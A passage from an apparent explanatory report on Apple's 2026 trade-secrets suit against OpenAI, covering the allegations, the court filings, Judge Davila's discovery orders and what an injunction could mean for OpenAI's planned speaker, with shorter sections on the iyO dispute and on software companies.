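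Apple also alleges that OpenAI and io persuaded one of its suppliers to apply a secret metal-finishing technique for them by pretending to have Apple's permission. It says OpenAI asked another supplier questions about power and battery components that only an insider would know to ask. The finish could matter to OpenAI's first product, a speaker that Bloomberg reports has a metal body, but Apple has not alleged that the speaker uses it.

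Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. That is about the size of OpenAI's whole hardware group, though some may work elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI attracted them with better pay and the chance to work on a new kind of device.

Hiring so many people is legal in California, as is coaching them on how to leave, according to the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley in Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*. The state generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. But Lemley also said that if employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI" (Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026)).

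It is harder to say how engineers may use what they remember. An engineer who saw a glue fail at Apple cannot forget it, and will probably choose a different one at OpenAI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects that OpenAI may describe some of the disputed information as its employees' general expertise or its suppliers' own abilities.

To win under federal trade-secrets law, Apple must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that Apple took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendants misappropriated it. Acquiring a secret by improper means counts as misappropriation, even if nobody uses the secret. Apple could therefore win its claim about Liu's downloads without proving that OpenAI's device contains anything of Apple's.

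### The injunction request and OpenAI's rebuttal

On August 3, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI, Tan and Liu from "accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing" its proprietary information (Claims Journal, *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case*, 2026). Apple argued that it could not wait for a trial because OpenAI might build the secrets into its products, forcing Apple to compete against its own technology (Fortune, 2026).

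Apple says OpenAI had already agreed to three of Apple's five demands, including one to preserve evidence, according to 9to5Mac. The companies could not agree on forensic inspections of devices and accounts or on a search of OpenAI's systems for Apple's information. Those two measures would reveal the most about any Apple information OpenAI has, but would also expose the most of OpenAI's own work.

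OpenAI published a rebuttal, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), the same day. In it, the company says it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. OpenAI also released messages and emails, which only partly support its case.

The messages show that Apple employees kept asking Liu for help after he left. One copied files from his account, and in March some were still consulting him about a power design. Another Apple employee asked to leave that conversation, calling it "highly irregular." This makes Apple look careless with its secrets. But the messages do not explain what Liu allegedly wrote to Peng, or why he would have downloaded dozens of files.

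The emails concern a letter that Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, sent to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, in February. Gross also sent Chang an email meant for a former Apple employee, thanking that person for a phone call. Apple claimed in its complaint that OpenAI never responded to the letter, but Chang, who had never spoken to Gross, asked Apple whether Gross really represented it. Apple confirmed that he did and referred Chang to Gross's firm. The published emails end there.

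Chang responded, but these emails contain no answer to the letter itself. OpenAI also says Apple told it that Apple was "resolving any issues." Gross used those words in a follow-up email to describe the former employee's offer of cooperation, not to say that Apple's concerns about OpenAI were close to settled.

On August 5, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Apple had not properly identified any protectable secrets. Apple replied in a 32-page brief that the court should settle such factual disputes after discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other (MacRumors, 2026). Each position has some logic, since OpenAI cannot easily defend itself against a vague accusation and Apple cannot fully list what OpenAI allegedly took without seeing OpenAI's files.

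OpenAI filed its opposition to the injunction on August 31, calling the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" and blaming Apple's "sloppy procedures," according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). Apple's procedures matter legally because information it did not take reasonable steps to protect would not qualify as a trade secret. Apple had described the bug as rare and quickly fixed. Also on August 31, Apple accused OpenAI of actively destroying evidence.

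### What the judge has ordered

On October 13, Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), the defendants had 14 days to hand over Liu's private messages with Peng and the guides they used to interview Apple candidates. They also had to provide the forensic images they had already made, which are exact copies of a device's storage and can include traces of deleted files. Davila also allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath.

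Davila refused to speed up Apple's access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. Those documents might show whether OpenAI's hardware uses Apple's methods, but they would also let Apple study a competitor's unreleased products. He called OpenAI's objection that Apple wanted to rummage through its files "not entirely frivolous."

Experts for both sides had also examined Liu's devices. Apple's expert concluded that he used an Apple trade-secret file in March, when he already worked at OpenAI. The defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used one with an AI platform. Both could be right, because Liu could have used a file without putting it into an AI platform. Davila did not choose between the two findings.

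At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But he called Apple's proposal to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets a "huge ask." Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, said Apple would limit the inspections to a small number of employees. "They don't have 400 bad apples, your honor, they have a few bad apples," he said. In its complaint, Apple had made the much broader claim that the theft extended to "every level" of OpenAI.

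Hours before the hearing, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Apple. It said a former employee who returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. It said the employee had also presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Apple said it had found no evidence for the accusation. OpenAI said the files included manufacturing data and supplier information, which suggests work on the device had gone well beyond a first prototype.

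After the hearing, OpenAI offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued. It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. A company can promise not to use something it denies having, especially when a judge has just said he is likely to forbid its use. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating the offer as close to an admission that OpenAI has the secrets.

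Davila later ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (October 28, 2026).

### What an injunction would do to a 2027 launch

In its complaint, Apple asks the court to stop the defendants from possessing, using or disclosing its secrets and to make them return its property. It does not specifically ask for a ban on selling OpenAI's device. Under an order like the one Davila described in October, OpenAI could still launch a speaker in 2027 if it could build one without Apple's secrets.

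If the metal finish did use Apple's technique, OpenAI would have to replace it. Doing so before tooling might take a few weeks of design work and new samples. After the production test run, it could easily take three to six months, because OpenAI might need different equipment, more durability tests and perhaps another supplier. A delay of that length could push the release of a speaker planned for early 2027 past the summer, or one planned for the autumn past Christmas.

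A sales ban would stop the whole product, even if Apple's secrets affected only one part of it. If OpenAI had already built a million speakers for $250 each, it would be left with $250 million of stock it could not sell. An order against using the secrets could have a similar effect if every finished speaker contained them and OpenAI could not remove them. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to settle which techniques it may use before it starts mass production.

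Lowenstein Sandler warns that an injunction could also restrict OpenAI's relationships with suppliers or the work of former Apple employees. Losing the employees' work would be especially disruptive, because hundreds of engineers are much harder to replace than a metal finish. But federal law bars courts from keeping people out of a job merely because of what they know. Davila's remarks at the hearing also suggested that any order would focus on information, so a delay looks much more likely than a cancellation.

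The lawsuit can slow OpenAI down even without an injunction. Tan has to prepare for questioning while he runs the hardware group. Engineers who came from Apple may hesitate to suggest a solution if they cannot show where they learned it, and suppliers may avoid work that could upset their largest customer.

### The iyO case

OpenAI's dispute with the audio startup iyO began over the name "io". iyO sued in June 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI announced that it was buying io. The names sound the same, and both companies were developing computers that people would talk to. iyO argued that customers might think it was the imitator because OpenAI is so much larger, which trademark lawyers call reverse confusion.

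Altman said that iyO's founder, Jason Rugolo, had persistently asked OpenAI to invest in iyO or buy it, and that OpenAI had turned him down. In April 2026, Judge Thompson issued an injunction that bars OpenAI from using the "io" name for AI hardware. The injunction should have little effect on OpenAI, because the company had already decided to drop the name before making any packaging.

iyO has since added trade-secret claims to the case, and these could be more serious. It had already sued a former employee, Dan Sargent, in July 2025, alleging that he showed Tan a confidential drawing of its unreleased product. Two companies have now made trade-secret allegations centered on Tan, though neither has proved them. OpenAI argues that its first device is a different kind of product from iyO's. That is a good reason to doubt that customers would confuse the two, but a weaker defense against a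 trade-secret claim, because a drawing can contain an idea useful in more than one kind of device.

### What a software company avoids

A company that distributes only an app does not need molds, a factory or a battery certificate. It has no unsold stock and does not compete with Apple for suppliers. It can also hire far fewer hardware engineers and has no use for Apple's metal finishes, so most of Apple's allegations in this case would not apply to it.

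Software companies also face lawsuits over names and departing staff. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain secrets about Grok. But a software company can often comply with a court order more quickly, because it can rename an app or replace disputed code in an update. A hardware company may have to change its tools, repeat its tests and decide what to do with the products it has already made.
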